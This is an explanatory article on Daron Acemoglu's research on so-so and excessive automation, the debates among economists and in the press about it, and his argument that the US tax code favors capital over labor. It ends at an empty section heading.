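# Daron Acemoglu's influence on AI labor policy, unions and policymakers

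## Acemoglu's argument about automation and work

Daron Acemoglu (born 1967) is a Turkish-American economist who has taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1993. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on why some countries are rich and others poor. In separate work on automation, he argues that much recent technology replaces workers while adding little to productivity, partly because firms face the wrong incentives. He also argues that public policy could steer invention toward tools that make workers more valuable.

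Acemoglu did most of the theoretical and statistical work with Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale. He and Simon Johnson, also at MIT, wrote *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gained from new technology over a thousand years. David Autor, an MIT labor economist who studies which job tasks computers take over, joined Acemoglu and Johnson for their policy papers on AI.

### The task model

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can assign to people or to capital, meaning machines and software. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing. In this approach, a welding robot moves welding from people to machines rather than making welders better at it. Economists often treat new technology instead as something that makes workers or machines more productive at everything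 they do.

The model arranges tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, with those best suited to machines at the left. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers receive 60% of what the economy produces. Automation moves I to the right, and if I rises to 0.5, workers receive 50%.

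That fall is the displacement effect. It doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, because total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share, and automation also raises output. Cheaper production increases sales, which increases demand for workers in the tasks that machines can't do. This is the productivity effect. In the example, output would have to grow by 20% to keep total wages the same. It could grow by more or by much less, so the model doesn't guarantee that total wages will be maintained.

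New tasks for workers raise both output and labor's share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this is why two centuries of machinery haven't driven labor's share toward zero. When reapers and harvesters spread across American farms between about 1850 and 1870, labor's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Over roughly the same period, industry grew and added new factory and clerical jobs, and labor's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

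They then looked for the same two forces in US industry data since the Second World War. Nobody records displacement directly, so they inferred it from labor's share of each industry's income. If that share fell by more than changes in wages and the price of capital could explain, they counted the difference as displacement. If it rose by more than those changes could explain, they attributed the difference to new tasks.

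| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| of which: productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| of which: displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| of which: new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period, displacement and new tasks cancelled out almost exactly. In the second, displacement exceeded the effect of new tasks, which reduced labor demand by about 10% over thirty years. The method's weakness is that anything else that changes labor's share will look like automation or new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their figures against robot use and the share of routine jobs in each industry and found the pattern they expected, but they conceded that changes in employers' power over wages or in firms' markups could distort the result.

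The table also shows that most of the slowdown in wages came from weak productivity growth and a smaller part from the shift in tasks. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which better machines left workers worse off, because if automation sped up after 1987, productivity should have grown strongly.

### So-so automation

Part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer is that much of the automation wasn't very good. They wrote that the danger to wages comes less from "brilliant" machines than from "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for a firm to buy. These technologies, more commonly called "so-so automation", replace workers but cut costs only slightly, so they create little new demand for labor.

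A firm might spend $100 million a year, including $10 million on wages for people who answer customers' calls. A machine that does their job 5% more cheaply would cost $9.5 million and reduce the firm's total costs by 0.5%. One that does it 75% more cheaply would cost $2.5 million and reduce total costs by 7.5%. Either machine would displace the same workers, who would lose $10 million in wages. But the first would free only $500,000 for lower prices or expansion, and therefore for hiring elsewhere, while the second would free $7.5 million. The larger saving has at least a chance of making up for the lost wages, though even that may not be enough.

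Acemoglu and Restrepo gave the example of automated customer service, which displaced human agents and which most people think is bad. Self-checkout is another example. In *Study*, a Robohub news story about his research, Acemoglu called the kiosk "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device."

Whether a machine is so-so depends on wages as well as engineering. The same robot saves far more when it replaces an expensive, scarce worker than a cheap one. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested that this may be why automation seems to have gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where middle-aged production workers were becoming scarce, than in the United States. A technology can also stop being so-so. In 2019 they thought that some uses of AI might be so-so, on tasks that were then hard for machines. Under their model, AI that does those tasks well and cheaply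 would displace the same work but raise productivity much more.

### Excessive automation

"So-so" and "excessive" automation are different concepts, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Automation is so-so when it raises productivity only slightly. It is excessive when there is more of it than would be best for society, which is judged by comparing what a machine saves the firm with what it saves society as a whole.

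Acemoglu and Restrepo make the argument most clearly in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025). Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays extra to keep people motivated. Economists call this extra pay a rent. (Higher pay for rare skills or dangerous work doesn't count.) A firm deciding whether to automate considers the full wage, but the economy gives up only what the worker would produce elsewhere by keeping them in that job. Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that automation is inefficient whenever the machine's cost falls between those two amounts.

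Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 in another job. That 35% premium matches the average that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated for the jobs that automation eliminated. If a machine can do an hour of the work for $24, the firm saves $3 by using it. But the economy loses $4, because it spends $24 on the machine to free an hour of labor worth $20.

So-so automation and excessive automation can occur separately. If a worker earns $20 and could earn $20 elsewhere, and the machine costs $19, the automation is so-so but efficient. Blocking it would protect that worker at someone else's expense. If the worker earns $40 but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and the machine costs $24, the automation is excessive even though it cuts the firm's cost for the task by 40%. A policy that stopped this purchase could in principle leave everybody better off. The distinction matters for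 anyone who wants to turn the argument into law, because the objection that automation displaces workers for small gains is about who wins and loses, and does not imply a market failure as the claim of excessive automation does.

They estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by about 3% between 1980 and 2016, but that the inefficient targeting of well-paid jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain.

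Rents are only one of the causes Acemoglu lists. Another is a tax code that charges firms more for employing people than for buying equipment and software. *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* (Acemoglu, 2023) adds the pressure on US companies to cut costs and hit short-run targets; the business models of the largest technology firms, which favor automation tools and digital advertising; and the industry's habit of measuring progress by "human parity", meaning how closely a machine matches a person. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) puts more weight on the last of these. It describes AI research as dominated by an ideology that treats artificial general intelligence, a machine able to outdo people at everything, as the highest goal. It also suggests that some managers automate to weaken a union.

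These causes are not equally well supported. There are estimates for rents, but Acemoglu and colleagues said that no authoritative figures exist for the claim that today's AI investment leans too far toward automation, and that they were relying on anecdote.

The argument about rents also poses a problem for unions, because winning higher wages raises the premium that makes automation attractive. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, a 2023 interview, Acemoglu said that a union that only asks for more money gives the firm more reason to buy machines, which he called a "Catch 22". He proposes that unions also bargain over the technology, which is what advocates mean by worker voice.

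### How much inequality automation explains

Acemoglu attributes 50–70% of the rise in US wage inequality between demographic groups to automation. The estimate, the most widely repeated figure from this research, comes from a paper he and Restrepo published in *Econometrica* in 2022. He cited it in his 2023 comments to the Senate.

Following the task model, the two economists sorted American workers into groups by characteristics such as education and age. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over since 1980 and compared it with the change in the group's wages. They also accounted for displaced workers, such as machinists, competing for other jobs with the people already doing them. Pay fell behind in the groups that lost the most tasks, largely workers without a college degree.

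In their 2025 paper, they repeated the analysis for 1980 to 2016 with rents included and got 52%. Lower demand for the displaced groups' labor accounted for 42 percentage points, and the loss of jobs that paid a premium accounted for the other 10.

Both figures cover the gaps between groups, such as high-school and college graduates. They leave out inequality among people in the same group, which automation appears to have reduced. Within the exposed groups, workers between the 70th and 95th wage percentiles, who had held the good jobs, lost the most, so wages in those groups became lower and more equal. The figures also leave out the split of income between workers and owners of capital. "Automation caused more than half of inequality" is therefore a misquotation.

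The evidence covers industrial robots, other automated machinery and office software, and the data stop in 2016, so they contain almost nothing about modern AI. Acemoglu told the Senate that most of his evidence predated AI. He pointed to one slightly later study, which found that workplaces whose tasks suited AI were early adopters in the late 2010s and reduced hiring at the same time. Applying these findings to the language models of the 2020s requires the theory and a judgment about what firms are using the models for.

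### What counts as evidence of influence

Evidence that Acemoglu is right about automation is not evidence that his ideas have changed policy. Access to legislators is the weakest evidence of such influence. His comments to the Senate forum show that someone in Congress wanted his view on the record, but legislators invite many people, including some who contradict one another, and an invitation does not show what they did afterwards.

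Shared vocabulary is somewhat better evidence, but it can easily mislead because a phrase can spread without its meaning. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) credited "so-so automation" to Acemoglu and Restrepo by name, but applied it to automation that eliminates jobs without creating new tasks and left out the small cost savings that define the term. Acemoglu himself broadened the term in the Equitable Growth interview, where he said that workplace monitoring has the same results.

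Acemoglu and a union or policymaker may also use the same words because both drew on earlier sources. The idea that machines should complement people is much older than this research. Acemoglu credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about it in 1949. With Autor and Johnson, he also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 for a partnership between human brains and computers. West Coast longshore workers bargained over the machinery that came with shipping containers, and the United Auto Workers at times won training and new job titles from General Motors when it automated. Acemoglu uses both as examples, so on this point he was learning from unions. A union that now demands "a say in technology" may therefore have got the idea from its own past contracts, even if it sounds like Acemoglu.

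Explicit citation removes some of that doubt, because if a union report or a bill's supporting memo names Acemoglu, its writers knew his work. They may still have settled on their position first and then looked for a well-known economist to support it, as is common in policy papers.

The strongest evidence of influence is an adopted measure, such as a law, a contract clause or a funding program, that can be traced to the idea. A drafter might say where a provision came from, or the match might be too specific to be a coincidence, as when sponsors justify a tax change by the gap between a firm's costs and society's. Dates also help, since a demand that a union was already making in 2015 did not come from a paper published in 2019.

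## So-so and excessive automation: the dispute among economists and in the press

Acemoglu was one of several economists who argued in the early 2020s that the AI industry put too much effort into replacing people. Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), a Stanford economist who studies digital technology, wrote in an essay on what he called the "Turing Trap" that there were "excess incentives for automation" over augmentation, meaning tools that let people do things they couldn't do before. He argued that as machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose bargaining power at work and in politics and come to depend on whoever controls the machines, but that they can still insist on a share of the gains if AI adds to what they can do.

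This is close to Acemoglu's complaint, but it doesn't require automation to be so-so. A highly productive machine would weaken workers' bargaining position at least as much as a so-so one. The resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, wrote that Acemoglu had "joined" Brynjolfsson and the journalist John Markoff in this belief, which sounds more like a shared position than one Acemoglu originated. His influence is easier to see in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), a blog post that works through the case for pro-worker AI and agrees that incentives and beliefs, as well as technical progress, determine how people use the technology.

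Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, rejected the choice between automation and augmentation. They argued that building AI to match human performance doesn't have to harm jobs and equality. Time's *A Hidden Upside of AI Automation* summarized their reasoning: if AI takes over a task that needs a specialized skill, people without that skill can do the rest of the job. Satellite navigation, for instance, lets someone drive a taxi without memorizing a city's streets. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson now classify such technology separately, as "expertise-leveling", and treat it as a trade-off because newcomers gain while the experts' skill loses value.

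Evidence on recent AI supports both sides. Garicano (2025) noted that AI assistants helped less experienced customer-support agents the most, but also that payroll data show early-career employment falling in jobs more exposed to AI. These findings are compatible, because a firm may need fewer novices if each becomes more productive.

### Employer power or technology

The most awkward objection for Acemoglu comes from the labor side. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer work at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group that calls itself the think tank of working people. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they blamed weak wages on employers' power, which grew as unions declined, the federal minimum wage eroded and policymakers tolerated high unemployment. They called technology a "convenient alibi" for those decisions.

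Their main target was an older theory that computers raised demand for graduates and lowered it for everyone else. Economists who hold it usually assume a competitive labor market, in which supply and demand set wages. In such a market, if graduates' pay rises even though there are more graduates, demand for them must have risen, and technology is the obvious explanation. But nobody observes that change in demand directly. If employers have some power to set pay, a change in policy could produce the same wages with no change in technology.

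They also looked at productivity, the usual measure of technological progress. Output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, when it should have grown quickly if machines had been displacing people unusually fast. In the late 1990s, when the internet did speed up productivity growth, unemployment was low and most workers' wages rose. They cited a study by Autor and Anna Salomons in which a 1% rise in an industry's productivity cut employment there by about 0.1%, while gains in other industries more than made up for the loss.

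Slow productivity growth is a weaker objection to Acemoglu than to the older theory, because so-so automation by definition barely raises productivity. Firms could have replaced many workers for small savings without a surge in output per hour. But Acemoglu and Restrepo conceded that a rise in employers' power could look like displacement in their data.

Acemoglu's recent work on rents doesn't assume a perfectly competitive labor market either, but it is about the extra pay some workers receive. Bivens and Zipperer are more concerned with employers' power to hold down everyone's pay.

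The two sides differ most over policy. Bivens and Zipperer cited hiring software from the mid-2010s that automatically rejected people who had been out of work for six months. Some reformers wanted to ban the practice. Bivens and Zipperer argued that a ban would only have moved jobs from one unemployed person to another, whereas more public spending or lower interest rates would have created jobs. They support contract clauses on AI, but they think national governments should strengthen unions and keep unemployment low instead of "trying to micromanage how AI is used in specific workplaces". Acemoglu also wants stronger worker voice, but he thinks governments should try to change which technologies companies develop. The hiring example doesn't refute his claim that the wrong technology eliminates good jobs, because it concerns who gets a fixed number of jobs. Bivens and Zipperer acknowledged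 that AI might have different effects from earlier technologies, though in 2024 they saw no evidence of this.

### Displacement as progress

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology, criticized Acemoglu from the opposite direction in August 2026. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* responded to that year's policy paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, which described a robot that installs cable as "not pro-worker". ITIF replied that if fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do something else and the country becomes richer. It said the same objection would have applied to the tractor. It also listed jobs with low satisfaction, such as packing and cashiering, and argued that people would be better off if machines did more of them.

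ITIF cited Bureau of Labor Statistics figures to show that displaced workers recover. Of workers who lost jobs they had held for at least three years, about 66% were working again, including 74.5% of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. The figures show that displacement doesn't usually end a career, but Acemoglu doesn't claim that it does. They are less reassuring about pay, because if "most" means only slightly more than half, at most about a third of all the displaced workers were back in full-time work for at least their old pay. The figures also cover jobs lost for many reasons, so they are weak evidence about automation in particular.

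ITIF accused the three economists of believing that "No one should ever lose a job." But it quoted their statement that displacing technologies are not "necessarily socially undesirable". Acemoglu's task model already includes the gains ITIF described, under the name "productivity effect." ITIF didn't address his claim that firms face the wrong incentives.

Its criticism of the label "pro-worker" is stronger. The criterion in the 2019 argument is how much a machine saves, while the criterion in the 2026 definition is whether it makes human skills more valuable. A cable robot that cut costs by 90% would meet the first but not the second. Anyone who treats "pro-worker" as the measure of good technology could therefore oppose machines that Acemoglu's own model favors.

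### Robots, wages and birth rates

Noah Smith, an economics blogger who has criticized Acemoglu for more than a decade, disputes the evidence. In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo reported that industrial robots had reduced jobs and wages in the American regions most exposed to them, such as Detroit. Smith called this result an outlier and listed papers that reach the opposite conclusion. Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. A firm that buys robots may hire more people while its competitors lay people off, so a study of firms can show job gains even when the region loses jobs overall. Even so, the 2017 paper shouldn't be cited as the settled view.

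Smith's newer objection concerns a 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott. They found that output per working-age adult grew faster in countries with lower birth rates, and that wages grew faster in American regions with lower birth rates. They argued that a shortage of young workers leads firms to invent and adopt labor-saving technology. Smith pointed out that this argument requires automation to raise wages, while Acemoglu has warned for years that it lowers them.

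In the task model, a machine that does work nobody is available to do displaces nobody, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had already suggested that automation goes better where workers are scarce. But if automation is harmful mainly where workers are plentiful, it should become less harmful as populations age. Acemoglu's public statements about AI don't usually include that qualification.

Smith also doubted the birth-rate paper's results. The link across countries loses statistical significance after the researchers control for education, urbanization and region. Within the United States, talented people may have moved from places like Gary, Indiana, to places like Boston for reasons unrelated to birth rates. If he is right, the paper is poor evidence that automation raises wages, and it does more to make Acemoglu look inconsistent than to weaken his case against so-so automation.

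### AI that saves a lot of money

Most of this evidence comes from older machines. The concept is harder to apply to modern AI, because a system that does a job well for very little money doesn't count as so-so automation.

In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, with labor's share of income at 60% and the stock of machines fixed, automating one more task raises average wages only if the machine costs less than about 19% of what workers cost. (Formally, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the workers' cost to the machine's cost has to exceed one divided by labor's share.) A machine that does customer service for a quarter of the wage bill falls just short of this threshold, but an AI agent that does it for a twentieth meets it easily, so although the people who used to answer the calls still lose their jobs, average wages across the economy rise.

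If AI is very cheap, using it to replace workers may not be excessive either. In the earlier example of a worker who earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, a machine costing $24 an hour was wasteful. If the machine costs $2 an hour instead, society gains $18 for every hour of labor it frees. The firm still has an extra incentive to cut a well-paid job, but cutting it is no longer wasteful. There may still be good reasons to compensate the worker.

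That conclusion depends on there being other work worth $20 an hour. *What Will Remain for People to Do* considers a world in which machines can do every economically useful task more productively than people. If such machines reduced the value of the worker's next-best job to $1 an hour, spending $2 an hour to free that labor would be wasteful again, but a firm paying the worker $27 an hour would still do it.

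Acemoglu has mostly replied that AI is not close to this. In a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by less than 0.53% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably do by the average saving on that work. He put these at about 5% and 14%, which gives a gain of 0.7%, then lowered the estimate because later tasks would be harder for AI to learn. The result is very sensitive to how good AI gets, since doubling both the share and the saving would quadruple the 0.7% gain to 2.8%.

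That forecast is now useful mainly as a record of how a careful skeptic saw early AI tools. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, criticized it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'* reports that Acemoglu conceded he had missed "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

He has hardly changed his estimate, though. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a June interview with Fortune, reports a figure of about 0.55%, with AI profitably automating some 5% of tasks. Acemoglu repeated the 5% figure in a July essay, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). There he compared AI to speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years. He described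 AI's successes in coding and radiology as impressive but confined to laboratory conditions. For coding this is hard to accept, since companies already use AI agents in everyday software work.

Acemoglu's low forecast also weakens his warnings. If AI takes over only 5% of work in ten years, it can't displace a large share of workers in that time, however badly companies design it.

### The Economist's attack

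On August 17, 2026, The Economist published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing", together with a hostile review of Acemoglu's new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* Much of the article concerned his Nobel-winning work on institutions. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the article revisited an old dispute over his data on colonial death rates. The article also criticized the 2024 forecast and *Power and Progress*, and quoted an unnamed economist who accused him of using models to promote "populist policies" that had already failed. Flaws in the colonial data may affect how much readers trust Acemoglu's judgment, but they have no bearing on whether American firms automate too much.

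Acemoglu wrote on X that The Economist's article "feels like a hit piece" and asked for space to respond. The magazine published his letter on August 21. Yıldız (2026) reported in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* that Acemoglu wrote that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, it was the magazine's criticism that was unconvincing. The article had claimed that economists admit their doubts about him after a few drinks. According to Il Post's *L'"Economist" contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026), Acemoglu asked whether the magazine would print a letter saying that, after a few drinks, most people tell him The Economist is no longer worth subscribing to.

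His defenders mostly questioned the magazine's motives. In a Project Syndicate column reprinted by the Dhaka Courier, the economist Eran Yashiv noted that the article reviewed old academic disputes and ended with AI policy, where the magazine said they "could end up mattering a great deal". He argued that the real aim was to discredit a leading advocate of worker-centered AI. He also noted that the chief executive of The Economist's largest shareholder sits on Meta's board, though he acknowledged that the magazine wasn't necessarily following orders. None of this answers the criticism of the productivity forecast. Yashiv wrote that the real question was who should have power over AI, not whether all of Acemoglu's findings from 2001 hold up. That is fair about the work on colonies, but the case for steering AI does depend on his estimates about automation.

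Other defenders were more critical of Acemoglu. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* defended him from the left but called his proposals "all too vague". The blogger Maia Mindel, in *Extraordinary Machine*, thought that he and his critics both had the wrong answers but that only he was asking the right questions. She found his reply to *The Economist* unconvincing. Even Smith, whom *The Economist* quoted as a critic, said that the article's criticisms were usually justified but didn't discredit Acemoglu as a researcher, because most leading economists' work has similar weaknesses.

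### The exchange with Joshua Gans

Acemoglu and Gans had a more substantive argument in October 2026, when Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI on X and Gans answered each one. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the questions and answers. Acemoglu first asked whether the danger was superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", by which he meant models that pursue badly specified goals and become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. He favored keeping AI within safe domains.

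Gans objected that such walls would have kept AI away from most of its current users and left experiments to a few organizations. He preferred to let people try things and deal with harm as it appears, as societies do with flawed human beings. But he accepted part of Acemoglu's premise. He wrote that someone always chooses what a machine-learning system aims for, and that people in AI labs are imposing their choices on everyone else. This supports Acemoglu's view that people decide the direction of technology, though Gans disagrees with him about who should decide and when.

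In his second question Acemoglu argued that if AI is even half as important as its developers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He rejected many of the objections he considered, which included that voters don't understand AI well enough and that competition among labs will produce good results. His argument was now about democratic control of AI in general and no longer involved small cost savings.

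### Evidence of reach

The summer's dispute brought Acemoglu's views on AI press coverage well beyond the United States. In Switzerland, Knuchel attributed the attack to his opinions on AI and liberalism in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* (2026). In Finland, Maliranta asked how much weight readers should give to an argument and how much to the person making it in *Acemoglulla on asiaa* (2026), an editorial for a labor research institute's magazine. In October the Indian news agency IANS covered his July essay in *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). Such coverage is good evidence of his prominence but much weaker evidence that readers accepted his diagnosis.

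His opponents' choice of subject is better evidence of his influence. ITIF urged readers to stop treating "pro-worker" as the decisive test of technology, which suggests that some people were using that test. Agrawal and colleagues organized a paper around the claim that automation and augmentation are alternatives, though that framing belongs to Brynjolfsson at least as much as to Acemoglu. Acemoglu's original concept, "so-so automation", has had less success. ITIF and Smith both argued against him at length without using the phrase.

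No survey seems to have asked economists or officials whether Acemoglu changed their minds about automation. The closest is the Institute for Replication survey that Mindel described, which found that economists largely accepted the theory in his work on institutions but not the statistics. According to a figure Acemoglu cited in his July essay, 52% of Americans worry about what AI will do to their own jobs, but that worry could have come from many places, including the AI companies' own predictions.

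## The tax bias toward capital in tax debates

Acemoglu's claim that the US taxes labor more heavily than capital is the easiest part of his argument for a legislature to act on, because he has quantified it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that taxes take about 25.5% of what American firms spend on labor. They estimated that taxes on equipment and software took about 10% of the return on those investments in the 2010s, and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In his 2023 comments to the Senate, Acemoglu put the rates at 25–30% for labor and about 5% for equipment and software.

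Suppose that, before tax, a worker costs a firm $100 and a machine that can do the same job costs $115. With taxes of 25% on labor and 5% on machines, the firm pays $125 for the worker or $120.75 for the machine. It buys the machine, even though the machine uses $15 more of the economy's resources. With a tax of 15% on both, the worker would cost $115 and the machine $132.25, and the firm would keep the worker.

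### Where the rates come from

The United States has no single tax on labor or on capital, so the three economists combined several. For labor, they added the 15.3% payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10%. They then adjusted for health insurance and other benefits, which workers value at about 65 cents for each dollar employers spend. When they also counted the welfare and disability payments that people lose by taking a job, the rate rose from 25.5% to 33.5%.

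For capital, they compared what an investment earns with what investors keep:

τ = 1 − r / (m − d)

Here m is what a dollar of equipment earns in a year, d is the value it loses in that year, and r is the investors' return after tax. If m − d is 5 cents and investors keep 4.5 cents, the effective tax rate τ is 10%. They calculated the rate separately for software, equipment and buildings, for different types of company, and for investments financed with loans or with shareholders' money, then averaged the results.

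Much of the gap comes from deductions. A firm normally subtracts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years. "Bonus depreciation" lets it subtract some or all of the cost in the first year, which is worth more because the tax saving comes sooner. The effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and more generous depreciation explains about half of that fall. Firms that borrow can also deduct the interest, and the two deductions together can turn the tax into a subsidy.

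The $115 machine example is simpler than the real tax code because it applies both rates to the whole cost. A tax on capital applies only to the return left after the machine's depreciation. Software loses about a quarter of its value each year. If investors want a 4% return after tax, raising the tax on software from 5% to 25% would add only about 4% to the yearly cost of using it. Payroll tax applies to the whole wage, so cutting it by a few points does more to change the firm's choice.

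### The rates the model recommends

Acemoglu and his coauthors then looked for the tax rates that would leave households best off while raising the same revenue. For capital, the optimal rate τ satisfies τ/(1 − τ) = A/ε, where A is larger when the government needs more revenue. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the supply of capital grows when its owners keep 1% more of the return. For labor, the formula is τ/(1 − τ) = A/ε − B, where ε is now the elasticity of labor supply. The term B lowers the optimal rate because employment would be too low even without taxes.

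They set ε at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, so without B the two rates would be almost equal. With B, the optimal rates are 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labor. These rates go further than the equal treatment Acemoglu recommended to the Senate, because they would tax capital more than labor.

| Policy | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Change in employment | Labor's share of income |
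|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system in the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | none | – | 56.0% |
| Optimal rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | +4.02% | 56.8% |
| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | 57.9% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | 58.4% |
| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% | 58.5% |

The automation taxes raise labor's share of income more than the optimal tax rates do, but the optimal rates raise employment much more. Households also gain more under the optimal rates, though the gain is modest, equivalent to a 0.38% rise in consumption, compared with 0.09% for the automation tax alone.

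All these effects are predictions from a model. The economists presented the paper at Brookings, a Washington think tank. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said there that he was disappointed not to see more direct evidence that taxes affect automation. He suggested comparing countries or industries with different tax rates.

### Equal treatment and the automation tax

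In his 2023 comments to the Senate, Acemoglu proposed taxing spending on hiring and training people at the same rate as spending on equipment and software, rather than adding an automation tax. He listed three ways to do this: cutting or abolishing payroll taxes, trimming deductions for capital, or raising corporate income taxes.

A large payroll tax cut would require other funding for Social Security and Medicare. Raising the corporate tax rate may do nothing to discourage automation. If a firm can deduct a machine's full cost immediately, a higher rate increases both the tax on the machine's profit and the tax saved through the deduction. These effects cancel out when shareholders finance the machine. If the firm borrows the money, the higher rate also makes the interest deduction more valuable, so the effective tax falls. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different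 model, where a proportional tax on profits leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. Acemoglu's proposal to raise corporate taxes therefore depends on reducing the deductions as well.

Acemoglu and colleagues supported an automation tax only as a second-best policy. In their model, automation needs no separate tax if legislators can set labor and capital taxes at their optimal levels. An automation tax helps if legislators can't cut labor taxes far enough, or can't raise capital taxes because companies would lobby against the increase or move abroad.

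With a 10.15% automation tax, a firm would automate a task only if the machine cut that task's cost by more than 10.15%. In the example above, the machine saves the firm $4.25 out of $125, or 3.4%, so the tax would stop the purchase. The firm would still buy a machine that halved the cost. A typical robot tax would cover both machines. The economists wanted to tax capital only in tasks that people still do relatively well, and in one version they combined this with a lower general tax on capital. When machines get cheaper in tasks that firms have already automated, the workers who do the remaining tasks benefit.

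They noted two exceptions. An automation tax may be useful even with optimal tax rates if some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. If past tax policy has already pushed inventors too far toward automation, the government may have to subsidize other kinds of invention as well as correct the rates.

### Objections from other economists

Lawrence Katz, a labor economist at Harvard, doubted that a tax authority could tell which machines replace people. The tax code sorts assets by type and lifespan, but two programs in the same category may have opposite effects on workers. He also thought it would be hard to recognize so-so automation in advance. Driverless trucks might at first save little and displace many drivers, then make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and local delivery jobs appear. He suggested subsidizing the wages of workers at risk instead.

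Eric Zwick, a tax economist at the University of Chicago, expected firms to relabel their purchases to avoid an automation tax. Consultants already help companies reclassify parts of new buildings so that they qualify for bonus depreciation. He wrote that an automation tax would "help promote the full employment of accountants". Acemoglu conceded that the tax's practicality needed more thought, and fell back on reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes. This was reasonable, because neither measure requires anyone to decide what a machine does.

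Another objection is that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment and, with it, jobs and wages. Zwick cited research by Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, who found that employment rose by about 2% in US counties more exposed to bonus depreciation, relative to less exposed counties. Wages didn't change. These results count against the view that firms used the tax break mainly to replace people, though another study he cited found that firms responding to it employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Automation may also keep a factory open even if it saves only a little, and Katz added that it had raised employment in French industries facing foreign competition.

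Acemoglu's model also predicts that tax cuts on capital create jobs, but at a high cost. In the model, the cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01% and cost the government $162,851 per job. A payroll tax cut with the same total cost would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job, and investment would still have grown slightly. The county studies therefore don't refute the paper, but they also don't test whether a payroll tax cut would have created more jobs for the same cost.

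The critics also disputed the measured rates. Zwick agreed that the tax burden on capital had fallen, but pointed out that bonus depreciation changes when a firm takes its deductions, not how large they are. Interest rates were low in the 2010s, so an early deduction was worth little. He worried that the calculation treated a temporary fall in tax payments as a lasting one. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which weakens this objection. The labor rate is also flawed because it counts the whole payroll tax as a burden, even though workers earn Social Security benefits by paying it.

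The choice of elasticity matters more. Robert Hall, an economist at Stanford, called 0.65 extremely low for capital and said that if the supply of capital were infinitely elastic, the optimal tax would be about 10%. Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14. At 6, with the other assumptions unchanged, the current rates of 25.5% and 5% are almost exactly optimal under the paper's formulas. Acemoglu replied that individual firms' investment may respond strongly to taxes while households' total saving does not, and that the best studies of saving put the elasticity near 0.7. Restrepo said the results held at values above 0.65. The paper shows this for an elasticity of 1, but the bias would disappear well below the top of Zwick's range.

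### What Congress did

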